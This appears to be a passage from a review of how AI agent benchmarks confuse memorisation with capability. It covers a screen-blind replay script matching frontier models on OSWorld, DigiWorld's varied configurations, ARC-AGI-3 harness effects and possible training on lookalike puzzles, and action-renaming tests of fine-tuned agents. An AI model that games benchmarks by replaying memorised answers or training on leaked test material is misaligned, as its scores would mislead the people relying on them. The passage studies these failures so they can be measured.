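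Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

A random split like WebShop's can't rule out skill that comes from extensive practice rather than general capability, because many of the test instructions will be close to something the agent has practised. Chollet makes the same criticism of tests that use unseen levels of a familiar game. These tests sample new points from a known distribution, so they measure only what Chollet calls local generalisation.

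People are used to inferring general ability from skill because the inference usually works for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have had the general ability to learn it. In the Bayesian example, q is small for a human chess player, but it may not be small for a machine whose developers can supply millions of games or write the search procedure themselves.

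Chollet goes further and says that no skill at a particular task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. If "demonstrates" means "proves", this seems right. As a claim about evidence it would be too strong, and Chollet's own discussion suggests why. Buying skill requires examples that densely cover the situations the system will meet, and for some tasks nobody can get them. Chollet cites work in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive by plain imitation. A high score on a task like that would be much better evidence of generalisation than a high score in a game that produces free data. (Chollet also believed that the deep learning systems of 2019 were similar to the tolerant table. The argument about measurement doesn't depend on whether that was true of them, or is true of later models.)

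Chollet's remedy is to account for a system's prior knowledge and experience when measuring it, and for how far the test differs from them. This outside knowledge would narrow the range of c, but the remedy is difficult to apply to an agent whose developers don't publish their training data.

### Are capability and memorisation really two things?

The two-mechanism model treats capability and memory as separate, but there is good reason to doubt this. A language model learns almost everything it can do from training data, including how to reason about a shopping list. If "memorised" meant "learned from training data", nearly all of its skill would count as memorised, and c would be close to zero for every agent.

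One way to draw the line more carefully is to ask what would happen without a particular example. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a paper on image recognition in the sciences, uses a definition that it takes from earlier work by Feldman:

mem(x, y) = P(correct on x | trained with (x, y)) − P(correct on x | trained without (x, y))

Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. If a model gets an example right 90% of the time after training on it, and 20% of the time without training on it, its memorisation score for that example is 0.7. Under this definition, memorisation is a matter of degree, and not every learned skill counts as memory. Calculating the score exactly takes a lot of computation because the model must be retrained for each example, so the paper uses an approximation that removes only the hardest 5% of the training examples.

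The definition would miss much of what matters for agents. Suppose an agent was trained on all of WebShop's training instructions. Removing any one of them would hardly change its success on that instruction, because thousands of similar ones remain. Its memorisation score would be close to zero for each instruction, even if it had only learned to produce "click" at the right moments and would fail if that command were renamed.

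Another approach is to look for the difference inside the model. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated components of a model's weights by curvature, a measure of how sharply the model's error changes when the weights change. Removing the components associated with memorisation made the model recite much less of its training text. It also consistently harmed fact recall and arithmetic, but the model kept its general logical reasoning and could still answer factual questions when given the source text.

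This is evidence that the distinction corresponds to something real in the weights. But arithmetic, which most people would call a skill, got worse along with the recall of facts. Language models may do sums with narrow, specialised machinery that has more in common with stored facts than with general reasoning. Either way, an evaluator could not assume that everything on the memory side of the distinction is useless for new tasks.

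For evaluation, it seems better to distinguish general capability from memorisation by which changes an agent can handle. An agent that remembers what to buy for a particular instruction may still succeed when actions are renamed, but fail on a new instruction. An agent that has learned when to write "click" may handle the new instruction but fail when actions are renamed. An agent that knows one shop's layout can handle new instructions there, and perhaps new action names, but will have trouble in a shop with a different layout. All three learned from training data, but what they learned differs in how widely it applies. Chollet describes a similar spectrum, from local to broad to extreme generalisation. Broad generalisation covers situations that the system's creators did not foresee, and extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

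On this definition, c is no longer a single number. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 on WebShop, 0.65 after a renaming, and 0.40 in an equally difficult shop with different products and a different layout. Its capability is about 0.65 with respect to the renaming and about 0.40 with respect to the new shop. Neither figure is the agent's "true" capability. A company deploying the agent in its own shop would care about the 0.40, while a developer who is only renaming a tool can rely on the 0.65.

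## Can a script that never looks at the screen match a frontier model?

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and then clicking, tapping or typing. On some benchmarks, it can succeed without seeing the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a script similar to Block's lookup table. The script is about 1 MB and stores one recorded list of actions for each task, which it replays identically every time without receiving any information about what is on the screen.

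The Meta researchers took the recordings from a frontier model's successful attempts. For each benchmark, they chose the model that did best and compared the script with that model.

| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Source model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
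| DigiWorld (phone) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On OSWorld and MobileWorld, the script did better than the model it copied. The MobileWorld figures cover only 96 of its 201 tasks, because the researchers left out tasks that needed outside services, ran unreliably on their machines, or that every model failed. They designed their own benchmark, DigiWorld, to resist this kind of replay.

A script that replays a model's recorded actions can beat the model, because it repeats one past success instead of having to solve the task again on each attempt. If a model completes a task one time in five and someone records that success, the script will complete the task every time it runs.

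### Why the script's score equals pass@k

D'Oro and colleagues prove an exact version of this. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, and the source agent completes task i with probability pᵢ on any one attempt. The agent tries each task k times, independently, and the script keeps one successful attempt if there is one. Suppose also that each task always starts from the same state, and that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same state always have the same result. Then

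expected success rate of the script = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] = pass@k

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks.

An attempt at task i fails with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. If they all fail, the script has nothing to replay and fails too. If any attempt succeeds, the script replays its recorded actions. The task starts from the same state as before, so these actions lead to the same final state, and the grader accepts it again. The script therefore completes task i with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and averaging over the tasks gives pass@k.

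The script's expected score is also never below the agent's. If q = 1 − pᵢ is the chance of failing a single attempt, then qᵏ can't be larger than q, because multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by itself never increases it. The script's expected score is strictly higher if k is more than 1 and the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on at least one task.

Here is an example with three tasks, on which the agent's success probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1:

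| Recorded attempts per task (k) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Script's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.410 | 0.793 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.878 | 0.959 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The agent's mean score is 0.50, however often it runs. With five recorded attempts per task, the script's expected score is about 0.79, and most of the gain comes from the task that the agent completes half the time. With enough attempts, the script approaches a perfect score, as long as the agent has some chance of completing each task.

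D'Oro and colleagues don't report how many attempts they recorded for the real scripts, but the number can be partly inferred from the scores. With k = 1, pass@k is the ordinary success rate, so a script made from one attempt per task should roughly tie with its source. On OSWorld the script led by half a point, or about two tasks out of 369. Perhaps the team recorded few attempts, or Claude tends to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time. Some replays may also have failed, since the real benchmarks are not perfectly deterministic. On MobileWorld the script led by about eight tasks out of 96, which would be easier to explain if the team had several attempts to choose from.

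The paper concludes that pass@k on a fixed benchmark "measures memorization capacity rather than agent capability". This seems too strong. The script's score equals the agent's pass@k, but an agent had to find each solution before the script could replay it, and pass@k measures how often the agent could do that. The grader had also already identified which attempts worked, which helped the script but not the agent.

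Their practical objection to pass@k is better. Researchers introduced the measure for code generation, where a programmer can generate five candidate programs, test them all and keep one that works, and the failed programs do no harm. But an agent that pays the wrong person on its first attempt and the right person on its second has still made both payments, so anyone deploying it needs to know how often it succeeds on the first attempt.

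### What the tie means for the frontier model

The team at Meta built an agent that scores 71.1% on OSWorld from memory alone. In the two-mechanism model, this agent has c = 0 and m = 0.711.

The script's score doesn't show that Claude reached 70.6% by replaying memorised actions. A photocopy of a good exam paper would get the same mark as the original, but that wouldn't be evidence that the student had cheated. Claude could have succeeded by replay only if its training included working solutions to these tasks. This could happen if a developer used OSWorld's tasks for reinforcement learning, which would reward whatever actions work from those 369 starting points. The experiment doesn't test whether any developer did this.

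On DigiWorld, Claude completed 45.7% of the tasks, while a script that blindly replayed Claude's successful runs completed 6.9%. Blind replay could therefore account for only about 7 of Claude's 46 percentage points, and the other 39 must come from something more flexible. That could still be a looser kind of familiarity, such as knowing that payment apps usually have a "Send" button on the first screen.

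Comparing Claude's 70.6% on OSWorld with its 45.7% on DigiWorld doesn't show how much of the OSWorld score depends on fixed starting states, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and devices. To measure that, someone would have to vary the starting states in OSWorld.

### How DigiWorld defeats the script

DigiWorld has 15 hand-built Android apps, including a bank, an email client, a music player and a food delivery service. Its 387 task templates have blanks for the details, as in "Send $<amount> to <recipient>". The software can change the task details, the app's data, its appearance and its opening screen independently of one another.

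For example, one run might ask the agent to send $50 to Alice in a light-coloured app that has three contacts and opens on its home screen. Another run might keep the request and colours but have fifty contacts and open on the settings page. A recorded tap where Alice's name used to be would then change a setting or do nothing.

Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting states. With more than 4,300 filled-in tasks, that would make roughly 4.3 million combinations. Many would make no sense, such as a transfer of $200 from an account that holds $80. DigiWorld therefore runs three automatic checks before any agent sees a task, and its developers report that more than 3.2 million configurations pass.

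One check is that each task is coherent with the data set in use. Some tasks need extra records, such as an email for the agent to find. These records contain placeholders, which the software fills from the data set, so a smart-home task refers to a room that exists in that home.

Another check is whether each task is feasible. The developers write conditions for each task, for example that the account balance covers the transfer, or that a list with limited space isn't full. The software adds some conditions itself, such as that the home must have at least one room if the task mentions a room.

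The last check removes trivial tasks. The software runs the grader before the agent has done anything and discards the configuration if the grader reports success. This would have caught the τ-bench airline tasks that a silent agent passes. It would also discard legitimate tests of refusal, so a benchmark that includes them would need to grade them another way.

These checks show that a configuration is probably solvable, but they don't prove it. Nobody has completed all 3.2 million configurations, and one could still be impossible for a reason the developers didn't think of, such as a theme that makes a button unreadable.

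The script's few successes on DigiWorld were in simple navigation, such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place. It failed almost all tasks that depend on the data, such as searching and filtering.

D'Oro and colleagues also measured how much these changes affect the frontier models, by comparing pairs of configurations that differ in only one respect. Changing the theme moved Claude's success rate up or down by an average of 16 points, and changing the data moved it by 17. Much of this movement is probably chance, because a success rate based on a few attempts varies even when nothing changes. In an appendix, the researchers correct for this and estimate that the true success rate varies between configurations of the same task with a standard deviation of only about five points. If so, the frontier models cope with DigiWorld's changes fairly well, which is further evidence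 that they are not doing what the script does.

Testing this way takes more attempts because a template has more than 8,000 configurations on average, where a fixed benchmark would have one. The team sampled configurations at random to limit the total to 7,740 attempts per model.

### Five principles for a benchmark

D'Oro and colleagues generalise DigiWorld's design into five principles, which they call PRISM, and rate ten existing benchmarks for agents that work from screenshots. The table shows how many benchmarks satisfy each principle fully, partly or not at all.

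| Principle | Requirement | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | The grader inspects the software's internal state | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Realistic environments | The apps look and behave like real products | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Automatic checks cover every configuration before the test | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Sandboxed execution | The environment needs no outside services and resets exactly | 7 | 0 | 3 |
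| Multifactorial variability | At least two aspects of the environment vary independently | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Variability is the principle that stops the script from matching a frontier model, and OSWorld and MobileWorld lack it entirely. The other four principles make it possible to interpret the results when tasks are varied. Without integrity checks, for example, an agent's score might fall because a changed task is impossible, and the drop would look the same as one caused by memorised answers no longer working.

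Sandboxing and exact resets make replay easier, but they are still useful alongside variability because they let the evaluator decide what changes and repeat the test exactly. WebVoyager, one of the ten benchmarks, runs on live websites such as Booking.com, where a recorded script would probably stop working before long. But the evaluator doesn't control how those sites change, so when an agent fails, it may have relied on an old page layout, or the task may ask for something the site no longer offers.

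OpenApps, a set of simulated calendar, messaging and map apps, is the only existing benchmark with full marks for variability. It doesn't automatically check its configurations, and its apps are simpler than real products.

The researchers who gave these ratings were also promoting a benchmark built to satisfy all five principles, but a couple of the ratings look generous to the older benchmarks. The paper describes MobileWorld as completely isolated from external dependencies, although the team had to drop 40 of its tasks because they call outside cloud services. It also gives OSWorld full marks for sandboxing, even though browser tasks broke when live websites changed. The replay theorem would not hold exactly for tasks like these, because the environment can change between the recording and the test.

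### New levels and new games

Reinforcement learning researchers were varying environments to prevent memorisation well before computer-use agents existed. D'Oro and colleagues cite Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in 2020. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. An agent that has memorised a sequence of moves will fail on a new level.

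However, every new level follows the same rules as the old ones. Chollet said this kind of test measures only local generalisation. DigiWorld has the same limitation, since all its configurations belong to the same 15 apps. An agent with enough practice in those apps could do well in any configuration without being better at using other software.

The alternative is to build environments deliberately unlike anything the agent has met. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, took this approach in a benchmark released in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

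The foundation set up an in-house studio to make these games under shared design rules, and found that thinking of new ones was often the hardest part. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report, describes building hundreds of environments, of which 135 appear in the benchmark. To test whether two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games had too much in common.

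Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are private, and the designers intentionally made them harder than the public ones and different from them. The foundation has released its own counterpart to Meta's script, a program that replays human play and scores 100% on all the public games. Partly for this reason, it never reports public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

The score is a measure of efficiency and not a success rate. For each level that the agent completes,

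level score = (human baseline actions ÷ agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it earns 1% for that level. Later levels count for more than earlier ones. This penalises an agent that eventually wins by trying everything. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. It doesn't mean that a typical person could complete them all.

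### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the four frontier models on its leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By late July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

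Newer models show the same gap. The standard scores for the last three models in this table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's general list of results, and is presumably an adapter score, since the list gives adapter scores for GPT-6.2 and Argon.)

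*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness because of the gap, but its title overstates how much of the whole result the harness explains. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, more than a hundred times the best score in March. The adapter also lets the model keep only what it has worked out during the current game, which a human player does without trying, and doesn't supply knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from July. No frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once it could retain its reasoning.

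This memory differs from the kind in Meta's script because an agent that remembers what happened ten moves ago is learning during the test, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game. ARC Prize also reported in its launch-day post that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, though Constantin notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics.

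*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a smaller system, an agent built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and saves the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later.

### Training on the generator

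ARC Prize says that, because of the hidden games, "these games can't be memorized". That is a reasonable claim about the individual games, but developers can also train a model on many similar ones. They can generate practice environments with the program that generates the test environments, if there is one, or write a program that produces similar environments if the originals are handmade.

The foundation believes this has already happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier benchmarks of coloured-grid puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A model writes new puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, enough for a model to gain skill from training in the way Chollet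 described, even if every test puzzle is secret and new.

The foundation's evidence is a line in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but much weaker evidence of how much that training raised its score.

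Results from the foundation's competitions suggest that training on such puzzles can raise scores a lot. The 2025 winners scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model, using synthetic puzzles and further training during the test. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A model that small contains very little general knowledge, so most of what it learned presumably came from puzzles of this type.

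It is harder to judge whether the same thing explains the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation tries to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but outsiders can't see what a laboratory has trained on. Competition entrants can certainly prepare their systems, and one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights from reinforcement learning. The 55 "semi-private" games used to test frontier models pass through the developers' own servers, and the foundation acknowledges that this creates a small risk of leakage.

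On the other hand, practice on lookalikes should help less when the games have little in common. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. One of them raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. To reach nearly 100% on 55 unfamiliar games, a model trained on lookalikes would have to apply what it learned to games with different rules. That would be a fairly broad capability, although it might not extend beyond small puzzle games.

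The foundation concludes that designers who want to test generalisation will have to make their private tasks unlike any public examples. They will probably also have to keep replacing those private tasks. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applying known ones.

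## Do agents trained on demonstrations learn what tools do, or only their names?

An agent trained on demonstrations can respond to what is in front of it and follow instructions it has never seen, unlike a script that replays recorded taps. But it may still depend on the names of its actions, which usually stay the same from training to test. In February 2026, Gu and colleagues tested this by renaming the actions in 16 environments, a method they call PIPE.

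### How PIPE renames an action

PIPE is a layer of software between the agent and the environment. It replaces the action names in the prompt and in every observation with new ones. When the agent uses a new name, PIPE translates it back for the environment, so the tasks, the effects of the actions and the grading don't change. If the agent uses an old name, PIPE rejects the call with an error message.

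Each environment has two versions with renamed actions. One uses synonyms. In AgentGym's WebShop, for instance, "search" becomes "find" and "click" becomes "press". Several reviewers checked that the synonyms kept the meaning and did not change the task's difficulty. The other version uses meaningless symbols, so "search" and "click" become "z1" and "z2".

Six of the environments come from AgentBench and ten from AgentGym, a suite that also supplies training trajectories. Each suite has its own version of WebShop and of the household simulator ALFWorld.

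Gu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on trajectories with models that were not, which they call untrained. On AgentBench, the trained models are AgentLM, the Llama 2 models that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned. On AgentGym, they are four newer open models, two sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and Gu and colleagues also tested the same four without the fine-tuning. The AgentGym comparison is cleaner because training is the only difference within each pair.

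The score gap is the average renamed score minus the original one:

Δ = (score with synonyms + score with symbols) ÷ 2 − original score

### How much of the gain survives

On AgentBench's WebShop, the middle-sized AgentLM scored 61.2 with the original tool names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols, so Δ is about −57. The score of GPT-3.5, an older commercial model without this training, did not fall.

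The newer models' scores fell less. In AgentGym's SciWorld, a text simulation where agents carry out science experiments, the four trained models lost between 21 and 31 points, while their untrained versions lost between 4 and 7. The table gives averages over the four models for SciWorld and three other AgentGym environments. The scores after renaming combine the results for synonyms and symbols.

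| Environment | Untrained, original names | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original names | Trained, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 50.4 | 44.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| WebShop | 16.2 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 76.4 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 62.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 61.8 |
| SQLGym (database queries) | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

In SciWorld, training added 33 points under the original names but only 13 under the new ones, so about three-fifths of the apparent gain depended on the wording. The trained models were still clearly better than their untrained versions after the renaming.

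In WebShop, training added 71 points under the original names and 64 under the new ones, so about nine-tenths of the gain remained. AgentLM lost almost all of its performance in the same environment. Trajectory fine-tuning can evidently teach an agent more than the words "search" and "click".

Training raised the average score with the original names by only five points in TextCraft and lowered it slightly in SQLGym, so renaming could remove little or no gain. In AgentGym's version of the word-guessing game Wordle, training lowered the models' average success rate with the original names from 59% to 15%.

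### Calls to actions that no longer exist

The agent that kept trying to click while shopping for a shirt came from this experiment. In another recorded failure, the agent has to inspect a CD under a desk lamp in ALFWorld, where PIPE has renamed "go to" as "navigate to". The agent writes "go to desk 1", and the environment rejects the command with a message to use "navigate to" instead. The agent then writes "go to drawer 1".

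Gu and colleagues counted these outdated calls. In SciWorld, the trained models averaged between 3.7 and 14.3 per task, depending on the model and the kind of renaming, while no untrained model averaged more than 0.3. In ALFWorld, the trained models averaged between 0.3 and 5.5, and the untrained ones made almost none.

Renaming tools with synonyms can hurt a trained agent more than renaming them with meaningless symbols. The trained Gemma 3 4B made about four outdated calls per WebShop task when the new names were synonyms, but only 0.09 when they were symbols. The trained model whose score dropped most with synonyms fell from 85.8 to 50.6, but only to 75.0 with symbols. Perhaps a synonym such as "press" is similar enough to "click" to trigger the old call, while a symbol such as "z2" makes the model rely on the prompt.

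Untrained models have habits of this kind too. The "action name" in SQLGym is the marker that usually opens a block of SQL code, which any language model has seen very often. When PIPE changed the marker, GPT-4o mini still used the old one about once per task, and the untrained Gemma 3 4B used it almost seven times per task when the replacement was a synonym. Trajectory fine-tuning adds to the habits a model already has from its general training.

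Some failures were unrelated to outdated names. In AgentBench's database environment, an agent asked for the total number of medals won by the United States replied with the column heading "Total". It then invented two further questions from the user and answered those with column headings too. The renaming seems to have disrupted this agent's behaviour more generally.

### Interface Reliance

An agent might cope with new names when it has to, but still prefer the old ones. To measure this, Gu and colleagues built versions of the environments in which both names work and do the same thing. They count how often the agent uses each, and combine the counts into a number called Interface Reliance, or IR:

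IR = exp( average over tasks of log[(n_old + α) ÷ (n_new + α)] )

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of calls with the old and new names in one task, and α is a smoothing constant, normally 1, that prevents division by zero. This is the geometric mean of the ratios for the individual tasks. An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean a preference for the old names.

Suppose an agent uses the old name nine times and the new name once in one task, and uses each name four times in another. The ratios are (9 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5 and (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 1, and their geometric mean is √5, or about 2.2.

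 Equal counts always give a ratio of 1, whatever the smoothing constant.

An ordinary average of the ratios would let a few long tasks dominate. For example, in one task of the instruction-following game BabyAI, GPT-3.5 often used the new name once and never used the old one, while in another it often used the old name 20 times and never used the new one. The ratios for these tasks are 0.5 and 21, which have an ordinary average of 10.75 but a geometric mean of about 3.2. Agents also tend to favour whichever name the prompt lists first, so Gu and colleagues run every test twice with the order reversed.

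These are the values for AgentBench:

| Environment | GPT-3.5 (untrained) | Qwen3-14B (untrained) | AgentLM, middle size | AgentLM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.96 | 1.23 | 15.50 | 9.91 |
| Database | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 2.20 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Operating system | 2.72 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 3.90 |
| WebShop | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For AgentGym, each cell gives the value before and after training:

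| Environment | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.99 → 4.37 | 0.99 → 1.75 | 1.00 → 1.42 | 1.02 → 1.13 |
| BabyAI | 1.05 → 1.55 | 1.08 → 1.80 | 0.94 → 1.22 | 0.98 → 1.11 |
| Maze | 0.96 → 1.22 | 0.96 → 1.15 | 1.02 → 1.01 | 0.98 → 0.99 |
| SciWorld | 0.88 → 7.69 | 0.22 → 4.20 | 0.53 → 2.65 | 0.79 → 3.94 |
| Weather | 0.96 → 0.91 | 0.84 → 1.69 | 1.05 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.93 |
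| Wordle | 1.03 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

Training produced a strong preference for the old tool names in SciWorld and a weaker one in ALFWorld and BabyAI. It mostly made little difference in the other three AgentGym environments.

These numbers are hard to compare between environments because the highest possible value depends on how many calls a task takes. An agent that always uses the old name gets an IR of 5 if each task takes four calls, and 21 if each takes twenty. The value of 15.50 is about what an agent would get if it used the old name in every call and each task took 14 or 15 calls.

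That value also reflects AgentLM's extreme preference for a formatting label, not for the name of a tool. In AgentBench's ALFWorld, PIPE leaves the household actions unchanged and renames the labels that the agent writes before its thought and its action, so "ACTION" becomes "MOVE". The preference is still an interface shortcut, but it doesn't show whether AgentLM knows what "open" or "take" does.

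### The original score can rise while the renamed score falls

Developers usually save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score. To see what choosing by score might miss, Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the trajectories used to train AgentLM and tested it after each pass on AgentBench's database and operating-system environments.

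Early in training on the database tasks, the score with the original names rose, the scores with new names fell, and IR went up. The model was improving partly by relying more on the benchmark's wording. With more training, the scores with new names recovered and the gap narrowed. A developer who looked only at the original score could easily have stopped training at one of the more brittle checkpoints.

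The recovery was weaker on the operating-system tasks and occurred mainly with symbols. In SciWorld, the gap stayed wide for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B through all eight passes. More training therefore sometimes reduces the dependence, but not reliably.

### What else renaming changes

A lower score after renaming is evidence of an interface shortcut only if the renamed task is as easy as the original for an agent that understands the task. This isn't always true. GPT-5-mini, which had no trajectory fine-tuning, also collapsed on WebShop when symbols replaced the action names. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, two of the seven models without such fine-tuning lost more than half their score on average across the two kinds of renaming.

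PIPE's way of swapping words may explain some of this. It replaces an action name wherever it appears, including in ordinary sentences. In TextCraft's original prompt, the agent reads that it can get objects from the inventory. When symbols replace the names, it reads that it can "z1" an object from the "z2", and that it can "look-up the game z2 by z2". An agent could work out what these mean, but the prompt no longer explains them properly, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty of interpreting the prompt.

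Synonyms avoid most of this problem but are hard to choose well. In SciWorld, "read" becomes "peruse" and "inventory" becomes "bag". *EO-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse satellite data, also has a renaming test, in which "zoom" becomes "widen". Many people would take "widen" to mean zooming out.

Extra difficulty can't explain the whole SciWorld result, because the untrained versions of the same models faced the same new names and lost far less. It is harder to rule out in the AgentBench comparison, where GPT-3.5 differs from AgentLM in much more than training on trajectories. The AgentLM models are also built on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their collapse is weak evidence of how a current model would react to the same training.

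The two measures also give conflicting results for AgentLM in WebShop. Its score collapses when PIPE renames the actions, but its IR is 1.00 for the middle size and 0.93 for the largest, which suggests little or no preference between the old and new names. An agent with no preference would use the new names about half the time when both work, so it is hard to see why it would fail when only the new names work.

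But an agent can also get an IR near 1 without understanding both names. An agent that always picks the name the prompt lists first uses the old names in one run and the new names in the other, and the two cancel out. An agent that never uses either name gets (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 1) = 1 on every task. So a value near 1 is weak evidence of that understanding, and IR works better as a supplement to the renamed scores than as a replacement.

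Some of the test sets are too small to show much either way. AgentGym's weather and movie environments have 20 test tasks each, and its maze and Wordle environments have 25 each. With 20 tasks, one task changes the success rate by five percentage points, and a 50% success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points.

Gu and colleagues have since softened their claim, which now fits the results better. Their February abstract said that trajectory fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" interface shortcuts, while other models stay largely stable. The revised abstract, for the ICML 2026 conference, says that fine-tuning "can amplify" reliance on these shortcuts and that trained agents degrade sharply "in several environments".

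### Later tests by other groups

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, repeated the WebShop test on the smallest AgentLM, which has 7 billion parameters. Its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when they renamed "search" and "click" to "find" and "press". The drop in AgentLM's score therefore does not depend on one team's set-up or choice of synonyms.

They then retrained the model to remove the dependence, without new shopping demonstrations. They trained a copy of AgentLM to make the same choices as the original when the actions had neutral names such as "function_01", and penalised it if changing those names changed its choices. Afterwards, the copy scored 76.0 when the actions were named "find" and "press".

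The teacher could only pass on skills it already had, so AgentLM must have had most of the shopping skill all along, and its score collapsed because the new names kept it from using that skill. The renamed score of 5.5 shows how the agent would do in a renamed shop, but it greatly underestimates what the agent had learned about shopping.

The original AgentLM also scored 75.7 behind an adapter that gives the actions neutral names. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a larger AgentLM scored 3.1 with symbols. One possible explanation is that the adapter still accepts the old names, while PIPE rejects them. Another is that "function_01" is easier to recognise as an action than "z1".

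The retrained model could handle unfamiliar names, but when Tajdini and colleagues swapped the two names, so that "search" clicked and "click" searched, both it and the original model scored zero.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested misleading names differently in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 examples of using tools to look up places and do calculations. In their "semantic trap" test, they kept a familiar tool's name but changed its description to forbid the agent from using it. An agent that reads the description should choose something else.

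The untrained model's accuracy was 29.8 points lower on the trap than on the ordinary test. The gap was 67.7 points after 200 steps of imitation training and still 50.4 after 800. This is good evidence, from a single base model, that imitation training made the model rely more on tool names and less on descriptions. When Lv and colleagues replaced the tool names with random identifiers, the imitation-trained model also lost accuracy and called the wrong tools more often.

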